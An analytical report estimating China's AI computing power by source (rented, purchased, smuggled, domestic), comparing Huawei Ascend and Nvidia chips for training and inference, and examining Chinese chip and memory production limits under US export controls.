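It was unclear whether BIS could regulate rentals, since Congress had written the agency's powers with physical goods in mind. The House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would treat remote use of a chip as an export, but the Senate had not. BIS could still control the chips before they left for a foreign data centre, and in November it used that power to require licences based on who would use the chips.

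## How much of China's computing power is rented, bought, smuggled or home-made

How much a ban on rentals could hurt Chinese firms depends on what share of their computing power they rent, which nobody publishes. ChinaTalk made the most detailed public estimate in April 2026 by trying to count every chip that Chinese firms had bought, smuggled, ordered from domestic makers or rented. It estimated a total of 2.8 million H100 equivalents, about 36 percent of them rented. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

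### Adding up the chips

| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Rentals | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| All sources | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

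The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, and the H20 accounts for nearly half of it. The main uncertainty is over the estimated 198,000 A100s (62,000 H100e) bought before October 2022, because Nvidia sold that model worldwide and China's share is hard to separate. Nvidia designed the later models for Chinese customers, so their sales are easier to attribute to China.

Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 domestic H100e, from roughly 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, comes next with 470,000 chips, but these are so much slower that they equal only 70,500 H100e.

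Some of these chips are only partly home-made. A 910B contains one processor die and a 910C contains two, so Huawei needed about 1.9 million dies to make them all, fewer than it had bought from TSMC through shell companies. Chinese factories also made Ascend dies, so the totals don't show how many of the finished chips contain Taiwanese ones.

The Huawei figures are based on data from Epoch AI, which assumes that Huawei sold everything it produced and warns that this may be wrong. The domestic total therefore can't show whether Huawei has trouble finding buyers, and much of the argument over American chip sales depends on that question.

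American chips that Chinese firms have bought, smuggled or rented provide about 68 percent of China's computing power. The US government can cut off only the rented chips, which provide about 36 percent of the total. If every rental ended, Chinese firms would still have the equivalent of about 1.8 million H100s. Their capacity to train leading models would probably fall by more than 36 percent, though, because the rented clusters in Southeast Asia contain some of Nvidia's newest chips, while much of what remained would be H20s and Ascends.

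### Simulating what nobody can look up

ChinaTalk had no records from which to count smuggled or rented chips, so it estimated them using Monte Carlo simulations. An analyst gives each unknown quantity a range and decides which values within it are more likely. A computer then picks a random value for each quantity based on those likelihoods, calculates the total and repeats the process. ChinaTalk describes 200,000 repetitions. The middle result is the central estimate, and the middle 90 percent of results give the range around it.

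ChinaTalk estimated rented computing power from the possible sizes of the clusters that Chinese firms use in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. The biggest unknown was the size of Oracle's cluster for ByteDance in Johor. The range for INF Tech's cluster was narrow because its chip count is public. ChinaTalk then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals.

In an invented example, one draw gives 600,000 H100e in known clusters and a multiplier of 1.5, for a total of 900,000. Another gives 800,000 and 1.2, for a total of 960,000. Repeating this thousands of times produces a stable median but adds no evidence about the multiplier. An analyst who thinks journalists have found two thirds of all rentals will use a multiplier of 1.5, while one who thinks they have found a third will use 3 and get an estimate twice as large.

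One piece of news can also change such an estimate. ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100 equivalents when it included American prosecutors' case against Super Micro employees.

The range for the overall total, 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, is probably too wide. Its ends are roughly the sums of the four low estimates and the four high ones, so the total would reach either end only if all four estimates were far off in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation gives a range of 2.2 to 4 million. The rented share is more uncertain. With the other three sources at their central values, it could be from 25 percent (if rentals are 600,000 H100e) to 50 percent (if they are 1.8 million).

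### Working backwards from demand

A second analyst at ChinaTalk, working separately, estimated how many chips Chinese AI would need and also arrived at 2.8 million H100e. The calculation has four steps:

1. Running models for users takes 237,000 H100e working around the clock. Business customers are the largest group, at about 50,000. Some 300 million casual users need only about 1,000 between them.
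2. Chips installed for inference are busy about 55 percent of the time, so the work requires 431,000 of them.
3. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. If each training chip runs for four months a year at 80 percent use, it provides 2,336 hours, so training requires another 128,000 chips. This brings the minimum to about 558,000.
4. Many chips are in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation. ChinaTalk assumes that only 20 percent of the whole stock is in use at any moment and divides 558,000 by 0.2, which gives 2.8 million.

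The agreement between the two estimates is much weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible in the last step, where 10 percent gives 5.6 million and 30 percent gives 1.9 million. The method could therefore have matched almost any total in the supply-side range.

The last step also appears to count idle time twice. The 20 percent is the share of chips in use at a given moment, but the 558,000 already include idle chips. The number in use would be 237,000 for inference plus an average of about 34,000 for training (298 million hours spread over the 8,760 hours in a year). Dividing those 271,000 by 0.2 gives about 1.4 million, half the published figure. The method also can't test the 36 percent, because a workload looks the same on a rented chip as on an owned one.

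An official Chinese figure may be a better check on the chips inside the country. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a government speech that put China's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) If these are 16-bit operations, the total equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counted without rentals. The total would be about 800,000 H100e if they are 8-bit operations.

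Demand is also growing quickly. ChinaTalk calculated that China would need a stock of about 11 million H100e by the end of 2026 if its inference grew fivefold that year, as global use has recently done each year, and about 5 million if it doubled. Both numbers are too high if the method counts idle chips twice, and more efficient models could lower them further. Still, demand growing anywhere near that fast would give firms reason to use every source of chips they could find.

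### Other estimates of rentals

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives only a lower bound of 670,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) and an upper bound of 9 million for the computing power China rents.

The lower bound is the sum of the amounts journalists have reported. The upper bound starts from the 20 million H100e that the main chip companies sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves about 16 million. The leading American AI developers use about 5 million of those. After looking more closely at Nvidia's smaller customers, King concludes that about 9 million are available for rent.

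The upper bound is therefore the size of the whole rental market, which Chinese firms could reach only if nobody else rented anything. King thinks the true figure is probably around 670,000, if the press reports are accurate. That would reduce the rented share in ChinaTalk's count from 36 to 27 percent. By ChinaTalk's own figure, Chinese firms would rent about 11 percent of the available chips, which is not obviously too much for a country with so many large AI developers.

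The two estimates can't be used to check each other, because both depend on largely the same reports of deals. Only the chips' owners have the real numbers, and the big American cloud companies won't share theirs. The November 2026 rule may soon give American officials a better count, though they may not publish it.

### Other estimates of smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The cases that prosecutors and journalists have described come to nearly 300,000 H100e, so more than half of the median estimate is smuggling that nobody has publicly reported.

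Epoch AI's median estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because of the types of chip it assumes were smuggled. Its chip count is 23 percent higher, at 466,000 against 378,000. The difference grows to 47 percent in H100 equivalents (H100e) because Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

ChinaTalk's figure also contains a small conversion error. For 2024 it used an estimate of 140,000 chips that originated with CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, and counted each chip as one H100e. In the original model, about a third of the chips were older A100s, so Epoch AI converts the same estimate to about 103,000 H100e.

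Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the largest cases Epoch AI collected, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for roughly 140,000 to 210,000 H100e. This separate evidence makes a total of several hundred thousand more plausible, though some of the difference could be ordinary servers or goods that the two customs offices recorded differently.

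Using Epoch AI's median instead of ChinaTalk's raises China's total to about 3.05 million H100e. This lowers the rented share only slightly, to 34 percent, but adds about 200,000 H100e to the American computing power that Washington can no longer take back.

### Owned, installed and used

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers. China's share can look tiny or substantial depending on what is counted. This estimate covers officially sold Nvidia and AMD chips and Huawei's chips, but leaves out chips that are smuggled, rented or made by smaller Chinese companies. Epoch AI attributes rented cloud chips to the cloud provider, so the chips that Tencent leases from Oracle count as Oracle's.

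ChinaTalk's figures are consistent with this estimate after adjusting for the different definitions. The chips that Epoch AI includes come to about 1.1 million H100e, or 5 to 6 percent of the world's 20 million. Smuggled chips and those from smaller Chinese makers bring the total installed in China to 1.8 million, or 9 percent. Including rentals, Chinese firms can use 2.8 million, or 14 percent.

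In the newest estimate, published in October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production to count chips by location. It estimated that about 10 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 had ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. The Chinese figure is close to the 9 percent above, although the data extend to a later date.

China had a much larger share of the chips than of the computing power, at 18 percent of chips, according to 蕃新聞's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026). The average chip in China therefore had about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. The American share was still growing and reached 78 percent of new computing power in the first half of 2026. A B200 in Malaysia counts as Malaysian even if ByteDance uses it all day, so these figures don't measure how much computing power Chinese firms rent abroad.

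### What Nvidia's market share in China leaves out

Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, down 44 percent from a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Alibaba's T-Head had 7 percent of the market, Cambricon 5, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) puts the whole market at 2.008 million chips.

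Nvidia's figure of 678,000 cards is puzzling because the company sold very few H20s after the summer of 2025, and its H200 deliveries to China were still trivial in July 2026. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not specify which products it had counted, or whether they included B200s and B300s, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell in China. Most of the cards were probably weaker models that remained legal, and some may have been smuggled.

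The market shares mean little without knowing how fast each company's chips are. The table compares the two companies as if all of Nvidia's chips were as fast as an H20 (0.15 H100e) and all of Huawei's were 910Cs (0.77 H100e). It then adds 100,000 B200s (2.5 H100e each) rented outside China. Tencent's lease with Oracle covers that many chips, though their type is not public.

| What one counts | Nvidia | Huawei | Nvidia's share of the two |
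|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in China | 678,000 | 572,000 | 54% |
| Computing power in China (H100e) | 102,000 | 440,000 | 19% |
| Computing power including the rented B200s (H100e) | 352,000 | 440,000 | 44% |

Nvidia leads by number of chips but is far behind by computing power in China. Including one large lease abroad makes up most of the difference. The result depends heavily on the first assumption. If a tenth of Nvidia's chips in China were B200s, its share in the second row would be 37 percent instead of 19.

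The same arithmetic explains how Nvidia's share inside China can fall while Chinese firms use more of its computing power. Nvidia's shipments fell 44 percent from a year earlier, or by about 530,000 chips. If those were H20s, Chinese firms lost about 80,000 H100e of new computing power. The 36,000 B200s that ByteDance reportedly agreed to rent from Aolani equal 90,000 H100e, which would more than make up for the loss, although IDC's figures would still show Nvidia declining.

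Estimates of market share inside China also differ. TrendForce had forecast that foreign suppliers together would have 21 percent of the Chinese AI server market in 2026, while IDC's six-month count puts Nvidia alone at 34 percent. A full-year forecast can differ from a six-month count, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the two firms define the market differently.

Huawei's growth has probably raised the domestic share since ChinaTalk's April count, unless rentals grew just as fast. If its shipments in those six months were all 910Cs, they equalled almost half of the domestic computing power in that count. If Beijing changed its mind and let in the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, legal purchases would more than double, from 460,000 to 1.06 million H100e.

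### From peak speed to useful work

H100e measures only peak speed, so the estimates probably overstate the computing power of domestic chips. The DeepSeek researchers assessed the 910C at 60 percent of an H100, compared with 77 percent by peak speed. If all domestic chips fell short by the same proportion, they would provide about 700,000 H100e instead of 904,000, and the rented share would rise from 36 to 39 percent.

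How much to discount a chip depends on whether it is used for training or inference. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* explains that Nvidia's advantage is greatest in training, while Huawei competes better in inference. The H20's strength in inference affects the count even more. Treating each of the 1.5 million H20s as one H100e for inference would add almost 1.3 million H100e to China's total and lower the rented share to 25 percent.

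Leaving out the H20s and applying DeepSeek's discount to domestic chips raises the rented share of training compute to about 42 percent. Even that may be too low, because ChinaTalk's count doesn't exclude chips that have broken down. Nvidia also doesn't service smuggled chips, so firms may struggle to keep them running in the large clusters that training requires.

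## How Chinese chips perform, and what happened when AI labs trained on them

Chinese firms can switch to domestic chips more easily for running models than for training them. When DeepSeek runs models for its customers, one of Huawei's newest chips does a little over a third as much work as an Nvidia chip, probably a B200. Chinese companies have trained several large models on domestic chips since 2025, but the country's leading developers still mostly use Nvidia chips for training.

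### What the specifications show

The table compares single chips, mostly using their makers' figures. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second, and a dash means a figure has no reliable public source.

| Chip | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (W) | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 780 | about 1,500 | 128 | 3.2 | – | about $21,000, in a 384-chip system |
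| Huawei Ascend 950PR (Atlas 350 card) | 425 | 804 | 112 | 1.4 | 600 | about $16,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (fastest version) | 547 | 1,034 | 144 | 4.0 | – | – |
| Alibaba T-Head PPU | – | about 300 | 96 | – | 400 | – |
| Hygon K100 | 196 | – | 64 | 0.9 | – | – |
| Nvidia H200 | 990 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 | 700 | $65,600 in a Chinese tender |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 288 | 8.0 | up to 1,400 | about $46,000 for the similar B200, outside China |

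The Hygon figures come from the *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026), and T-Head's speed is based on ChinaTalk's conversion to H100e. Tom's Hardware relays the price of the Atlas 350 but advises caution, since AI chips have no real street price.

Huawei's new 950 chips have lower rated speeds than the older 910C, but they can calculate directly with 8-bit and 4-bit fractions. The 910C reaches its 8-bit speed only with whole numbers, which work for inference but poorly for training. A developer that wants to train with 8-bit fractions, as DeepSeek did for its V3 model, has to use 16-bit numbers on the 910C instead. The chip then runs at about 40 percent of an H100's 8-bit speed, lower than the 77 percent its H100e rating suggests. The 950DT also has more memory bandwidth than the 910C, which helps it produce answers faster.

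Huawei advertises the Atlas 350 as 2.8 times as fast as Nvidia's H20. That roughly matches the ratio of the two chips' arithmetic speeds, but the H20 has nearly three times the memory bandwidth (4 terabytes per second) and draws 200 watts less. The H20 could well be faster at decode, the stage that produces the answer word by word.

Two chips with the same name can differ. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) found many versions of the 950 with different numbers of working cores and amounts of memory. They say that only some of Huawei's processors and memory stacks meet the target specification, so Huawei combines the weaker ones and sells them as lesser versions. Nvidia sorts only its processors this way.

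### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei makes up for slower chips by putting more of them in each system. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs so closely that they can work almost as one machine, while Nvidia's comparable system, the GB200 NVL72, connects 72 Blackwells. SemiAnalysis rates a 910C at a third of a Blackwell's speed, but with over five times as many chips, the Huawei system reaches 300 petaflops at 16 bits, compared with about 180 for Nvidia's. It also has 3.6 times the memory.

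The Huawei system draws nearly 600 kilowatts, about four times as much as Nvidia's, and needs roughly 2.4 times as much electricity per operation. Even so, the electricity costs little compared with the hardware. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running the system all year would use about $400,000 of electricity, while the hardware costs about $8.2 million. *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* similarly finds that electricity is close to negligible in the cost of whole data centres, and that nearly all of the cost difference comes from hardware and construction. High power use also raises construction costs. At the essay's Chinese price of about $6 million per megawatt, a building with room for one CloudMatrix would cost about $3.5 million, though it should outlast several generations of chips.

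Large systems also spend more time moving data. In one training job on 910Cs, communication between chips took 52 percent of the measured working time before engineers improved the set-up, according to the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026). Huawei's next system is supposed to connect up to 8,192 of its 950DT chips, which together would match the 8-bit speed of about 1,800 B300s.

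### CUDA, CANN and the work of porting a model

Developers usually write a model in PyTorch, a programming framework that works with many kinds of chip. PyTorch breaks the model into operations such as matrix multiplication, and each operation needs a kernel, a small program written for a particular chip. Nvidia's CUDA supplies thousands of well-tested kernels and the tools to write more. Huawei's counterpart, CANN, includes a library of kernels, a compiler and software for passing data between chips.

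A simple model may run on an Ascend with few changes. A newer design often includes operations that CANN doesn't cover, so engineers have to write the kernels themselves. They can't just translate the CUDA versions, because an Ascend core has one unit for multiplying matrices and another for nearly everything else. China Telecom's *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes the second unit and memory bandwidth as relative weaknesses of the 910C. The engineers then have to divide the model among the chips again and check that it gives the same answers as on Nvidia's hardware.

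*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) is the best public account of this work. Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, ran two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a machine with 16 Ascend 910 devices. He had to apply twelve patches to Huawei's version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, and turn off several features meant to make it faster. One bug corrupted the model's output without causing an error. Under load, the chips sometimes crashed with error codes that revealed little about the cause, so a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. Throughput peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests and fell at six or more.

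Both models eventually worked correctly, and Yu concludes that engineering costs more than buying the hardware. He tested only one machine and one line of software. His models also strain the least mature parts of CANN, so simpler models should cause less trouble.

New model designs can cause trouble on American chips too. SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia's serving software worked badly with DeepSeek V4 at first, as did AMD's. Huawei and Cambricon both supported V4 on the day of its release. TrendForce says only Nvidia could previously do this, while other chipmakers usually took months. But launch-day support means only that a model runs, which is a much lower standard than running fast and reliably. Yu was still describing serious problems with a V4 model in July, more than two months after its release.

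The software has improved since then. Wccftech reports that Huawei's CANN Next imitates CUDA to make porting easier. On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek published Ascend versions of six of its basic software components, including TileLang, a language for writing kernels. Shan and Patel call Huawei's software "already mature and well developed", a much more favourable judgement than Yu's. The difference probably comes partly from timing and partly from users' engineering resources. DeepSeek's engineers can write a missing kernel themselves, while a hospital or small start-up has to wait for someone else to write it.

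### Training on Chinese chips in 2025

Training has two main stages. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, uses most of the computing power. Post-training then adjusts the model to follow instructions or perform particular tasks.

Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips. It achieved a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of 30 percent, meaning that 30 percent of the chips' peak arithmetic speed went into calculations the model needed. The rest was lost to communication, waiting for data and other overhead. An MFU of 30 percent is respectable for a model of this kind, but Huawei's own engineers had designed both the model and the software around the chips.

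DeepSeek had a much worse experience. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company, encouraged by the authorities, had tried to train its next model on Ascends but could not complete a successful run, even after Huawei sent engineers to its office. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Ascends for inference. The newspaper's sources blamed unstable chips, slow connections between them and inferior software. The account relies on unnamed people, but DeepSeek's later choices are consistent with it.

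### The models of 2026

By the end of 2026, companies other than Huawei had also reported training models on domestic chips.

| Model | Developer | Chips | Stage on domestic chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Image | Zhipu | Huawei Ascends | all training |
| JuZhou 1.0 (images) | JuZhou team | 224 Hygon K100s | all training |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | 50,000 domestic chips | all training |
| Seed-OSS | ByteDance | domestic, type not public | pre-training |
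| Xing 4 (285 billion parameters) | China Telecom | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | all training |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, adapted (1.6 trillion parameters) | Shenzhen Loop Area Institute | Ascend 910Cs | post-training only |

The claims about Meituan and ByteDance come from *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Meituan's run matters most because of its size. Even if each of its chips had only a third of an H100's speed, 50,000 of them would equal about 17,000 H100s, while DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. A run that large suggests Chinese engineers can keep a huge domestic cluster working, but it doesn't show how much time or money that took.

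China Telecom has described its work in more detail. Xing 4 uses 17 billion of its 285 billion parameters for each token. To suit the 910C, its designers gave it 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, so that the chips would spend more time multiplying large matrices, which they do well. This raised training throughput by about 10 percent. Keeping background programs off the processors that direct the Ascends added 5 to 10 percent on 8,192 chips but only 1 to 2 percent on 512, because delays matter more when thousands of chips have to wait for each other. These gains are all relative to China Telecom's own earlier set-ups, so they don't measure how the cluster compares with one of Nvidia's.

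The post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives a better idea of what a domestic chip can do. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports the Shenzhen government's claim that this was done on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. *SLAI T-Rex* describes what appears to be the same project. MFU was only 11.67 percent with the publicly available recipe. The engineers raised it to 34.22 percent by dividing the work differently, coordinating the Ascends better with the ordinary processors, and rewriting slow kernels with help from an AI agent. The same hardware then did almost three times as much work, so a firm without such engineers could have needed about three times as many chips.

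For comparison, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21 percent for pre-training on Nvidia's B300. A B300 has almost three times the 16-bit speed of a 910C, so it still did more useful work, at about 470 trillion operations per second compared with the 910C's 270 trillion. At those rates, 1.8 of the 910Cs would match one B300. But the two teams trained different models at different stages, and Nvidia's chips can do much better than 21 percent, as Meta reported about 40 percent for one of its Llama models in 2024.

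### What DeepSeek V4 used

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, and reports conflict about which chips it used to train the model. Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek had used Huawei's Ascend chips. The South China Morning Post wrote at about the same time that leading Chinese models still relied on American chips for training, and described Huawei's role as adapting its products for inference.

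The second account is more likely. According to *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), V4's technical report says only that DeepSeek had verified one technique, which spreads parts of the model over many chips, on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. If DeepSeek had trained a leading model entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, it would have had good reason to announce it. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) found that, as of June, none of China's top models were yet known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips.

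DeepSeek may now try again to train a model on Huawei's chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a Chinese newspaper with several industry sources. If DeepSeek completes V5 on Ascends and it performs as well as models trained on Nvidia's chips, the failure of 2025 will no longer be a good guide to training on Huawei's chips. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027.

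### How far to trust the training claims

Developers benefit from saying they trained on domestic chips, because officials want them to use these chips and investors reward progress. Such claims can also mean different things. For example, the AI company iFlytek says it developed its Spark-X2.6 model with fully domestic computing infrastructure, but the clearest figure in *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (Zhang, 2026) is for a 10,000-chip cluster that runs the finished model.

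China Telecom livestreamed its training cluster for three days in November. The livestream is strong evidence that the company has thousands of working Ascend chips, but viewers couldn't tell how many earlier runs had failed. Developers seldom publish their failed runs, though these are what a firm most needs to know about before it switches to domestic chips.

### Running models for customers

Huawei's early claims about inference were also favourable. In a 2025 paper on the CloudMatrix 384, Huawei reported that each 910C produced 1,943 tokens per second with DeepSeek's R1 model. DeepSeek had reported about 1,850 for each H800, a chip with the same arithmetic speed as the H100, but its researchers had put the 910C's performance at 60 percent of an H100's. Both assessments could be right for different workloads, but Huawei chose the workload in its own paper and had months to tune the software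 for it.

DeepSeek's figures from December 2026 are more useful because they come from a service with paying customers. *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (赵, 2026) reports that, at 80 percent load and off-peak prices, a Huawei 950DT running V4.1 Flash earned 117.9 yuan per hour, while a competing chip earned 318.1. DeepSeek didn't name the competitor, but 赵 infers from its software that it was an Nvidia B200 or GB200. On these figures, a firm would need 2.7 Huawei chips to replace each Nvidia chip.

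DeepSeek doesn't sell chips, but it has reason to please both Huawei and Beijing. Its result is more believable because it isn't flattering to Huawei, and DeepSeek published the code so others can check the result.

Charts that DeepSeek published with the code show that the gap depends heavily on how busy the chips are. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* takes these decode speeds from those charts, in tokens per second per chip.

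| Users per chip | Ascend 950DT | B200 | Ascend as share of B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

With few users, much of the B200's extra speed goes unused while the chip waits for data. As more users arrive, the B200 can process their requests together, and the Ascend runs out of capacity sooner. Providers want to keep their chips busy, so the near-equality at eight users has little commercial value. 钛媒体 estimates from the speed of individual answers that DeepSeek serves about 64 users per chip, which would put the Ascend at 47 percent of a B200 for decode. For prefill, the stage that reads the user's request, the Ascend stays at about 37 percent at any batch size.

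This version of the Ascend performs better than expected for a chip with only 18 percent of the B200's specified 8-bit speed. Good software is part of the reason. 赵 reports that DeepSeek's kernel for the attention calculation, which relates each word to earlier ones, uses up to 98.5 percent of the Ascend's computing speed during prefill. Further improvement in that calculation will therefore have to come mostly from better chips.

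### Half the market, but not the hardest work

*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, July 2026) sums up the market in its title. The first half is sound, though the date the share passed 50 percent depends on which chips are counted. Deng reports that TrendForce expected domestic chip suppliers to have 56 percent of China's AI server market in 2026, and chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves to have another 23 percent. By TrendForce's count, the two groups together already had 66 percent in 2025.

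The second half was also right in July. The two claims are consistent because much of the training on Nvidia's best chips happens abroad and so doesn't appear in China's market figures.

Evidence since July has somewhat weakened the claim about training, as China Telecom and ByteDance now also report pre-training on domestic chips. But Xing 4 has only a tenth as many parameters as Moonshot's Kimi K3, and Moonshot was still looking for more Nvidia Blackwell chips to train K3's successor. Nvidia will probably continue to dominate frontier training until a leading developer chooses domestic chips for its best model.

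### What switching would cost

For training, a CloudMatrix 384 costs about $27,000 per petaflop of 16-bit speed. At Nscale's $46,000 per chip, Nvidia's 72-chip system would cost about $18,000 per petaflop, so Huawei's hardware costs about 1.5 times as much for the same speed. Including four years of electricity and a share of the building's cost raises the ratio to about 1.6. That assumes firms can use the same share of peak speed on Ascends as on Nvidia's chips. If crashes, weaker software and the lack of 8-bit training halved the Ascends' useful speed, the ratio would double to more than 3. A reasonable estimate is therefore that training costs 1.5 to 3 times as much on Huawei's chips as on Nvidia's, and more if a long run fails.

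For inference, DeepSeek needs 2.7 of the 950DTs to replace each B200. If each 950DT costs the same as an Atlas 350, the 2.7 chips would cost $43,000, slightly less than a B200. The 950DT has much faster memory, though, and at a guess of $25,000 each, they would cost $67,500, or about 1.5 times as much as a B200. The Atlas price is for a bare card, while Nscale's price probably includes the server, so the true cost ratio is likely to be above 1. For a developer as skilled as DeepSeek, a ratio of 1 to 1.5 is plausible. Firms that have to turn off as many features as Yu did could easily pay twice as much as they would with Nvidia's chips.

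These prices matter less for inference than they seem to. At DeepSeek's reported revenue of about $17.60 an hour, even a $25,000 chip would earn back its price in two months of steady use. A firm with enough customers would gladly run its models on domestic chips at these prices if it could get them.

The earlier model of the firm's choice can be applied to inference and training separately, assuming that a cut-off would cost the firm two years' rent. For inference, where domestic chips cost 1.25 times as much as rented ones, the firm should stop renting once the yearly risk of a cut-off exceeds about 13 percent. For training, where they cost twice as much, it should keep renting until the risk reaches 50 percent. At a risk between those levels, the firm could sensibly move its inference to Huawei's chips and continue to train on Nvidia's abroad.

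## How many AI chips China can make

Chinese firms can switch to domestic chips only if Chinese chipmakers produce enough of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Together, the 2026 chips would have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s. By ChinaTalk's central estimate, Chinese firms were already renting more computing power than that in April. At that rate, replacing the rented chips would take Huawei's entire output for over a year and leave none for its existing customers.

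An AI chip consists of processor dies and memory, which a packaging plant joins together. The production step with the least capacity limits the number of finished chips, and in 2026 that step has been memory production.

### Processors

Huawei's processors now come mainly from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker and the only Chinese one with a 7-nanometre-class process. Processes with smaller numbers fit more transistors into the same area. Factories print many chips at once on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's capacity for its most advanced chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

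For a rough estimate of how many Ascends that could supply, suppose SMIC averages 50,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and uses a quarter of them for Ascends. The quarter is a guess, because Huawei's phones and other companies' chips need the same production lines.

The next unknown is yield, the share of dies that work. Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to contain one. In an example from Epoch AI, if 70 percent of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, only 12 percent of dies measuring 800 square millimetres would. The table applies the same rule to the 910C, which has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the newer 950, which has two of about 400.

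| Step | All wafers used for the 910C | All wafers used for the 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a year | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Dies per wafer | about 80 | about 140 |
| Share that work | 18% | 35% |
| Chips per wafer, at two dies each | 7 | 25 |
| Finished chips, if packaging ruins a fifth | about 840,000 | about 3 million |

Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the dies smaller to improve yield, and the table shows how much that can help. SMIC's real yields are secret, but even at half the yields assumed here, the factory could supply processors for 1.5 million of the newer chips.

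### Memory

Each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung, before the American ban of December 2024. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of them, or 10.4 million. Huawei's production up to the end of 2025 would have used about 7.6 million, including those lost in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, after a fifth are lost in packaging.

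This remainder depends heavily on the first assumption. If Huawei got 70 percent of the stockpile, 1.5 million stacks were left, and if it got 90 percent, 4.1 million stacks were left. Smuggling widens the range. Epoch AI estimates that memory smuggled in 2025 left Huawei with enough extra stockpiled memory for another 150,000 chips. It infers the extent of smuggling from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls the result highly speculative.

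Huawei could therefore have started 2026 with about 2 million to 7 million memory stacks. It would have had about 2 million if it got 74 percent of the stockpile and no smuggled memory, and about 7 million if it got 90 percent and smuggling was about twice what Epoch AI estimates. That is enough to finish 200,000 to 700,000 of the 910Cs. SMIC could make processors for 840,000 in the example above, so Huawei would run out of memory first.

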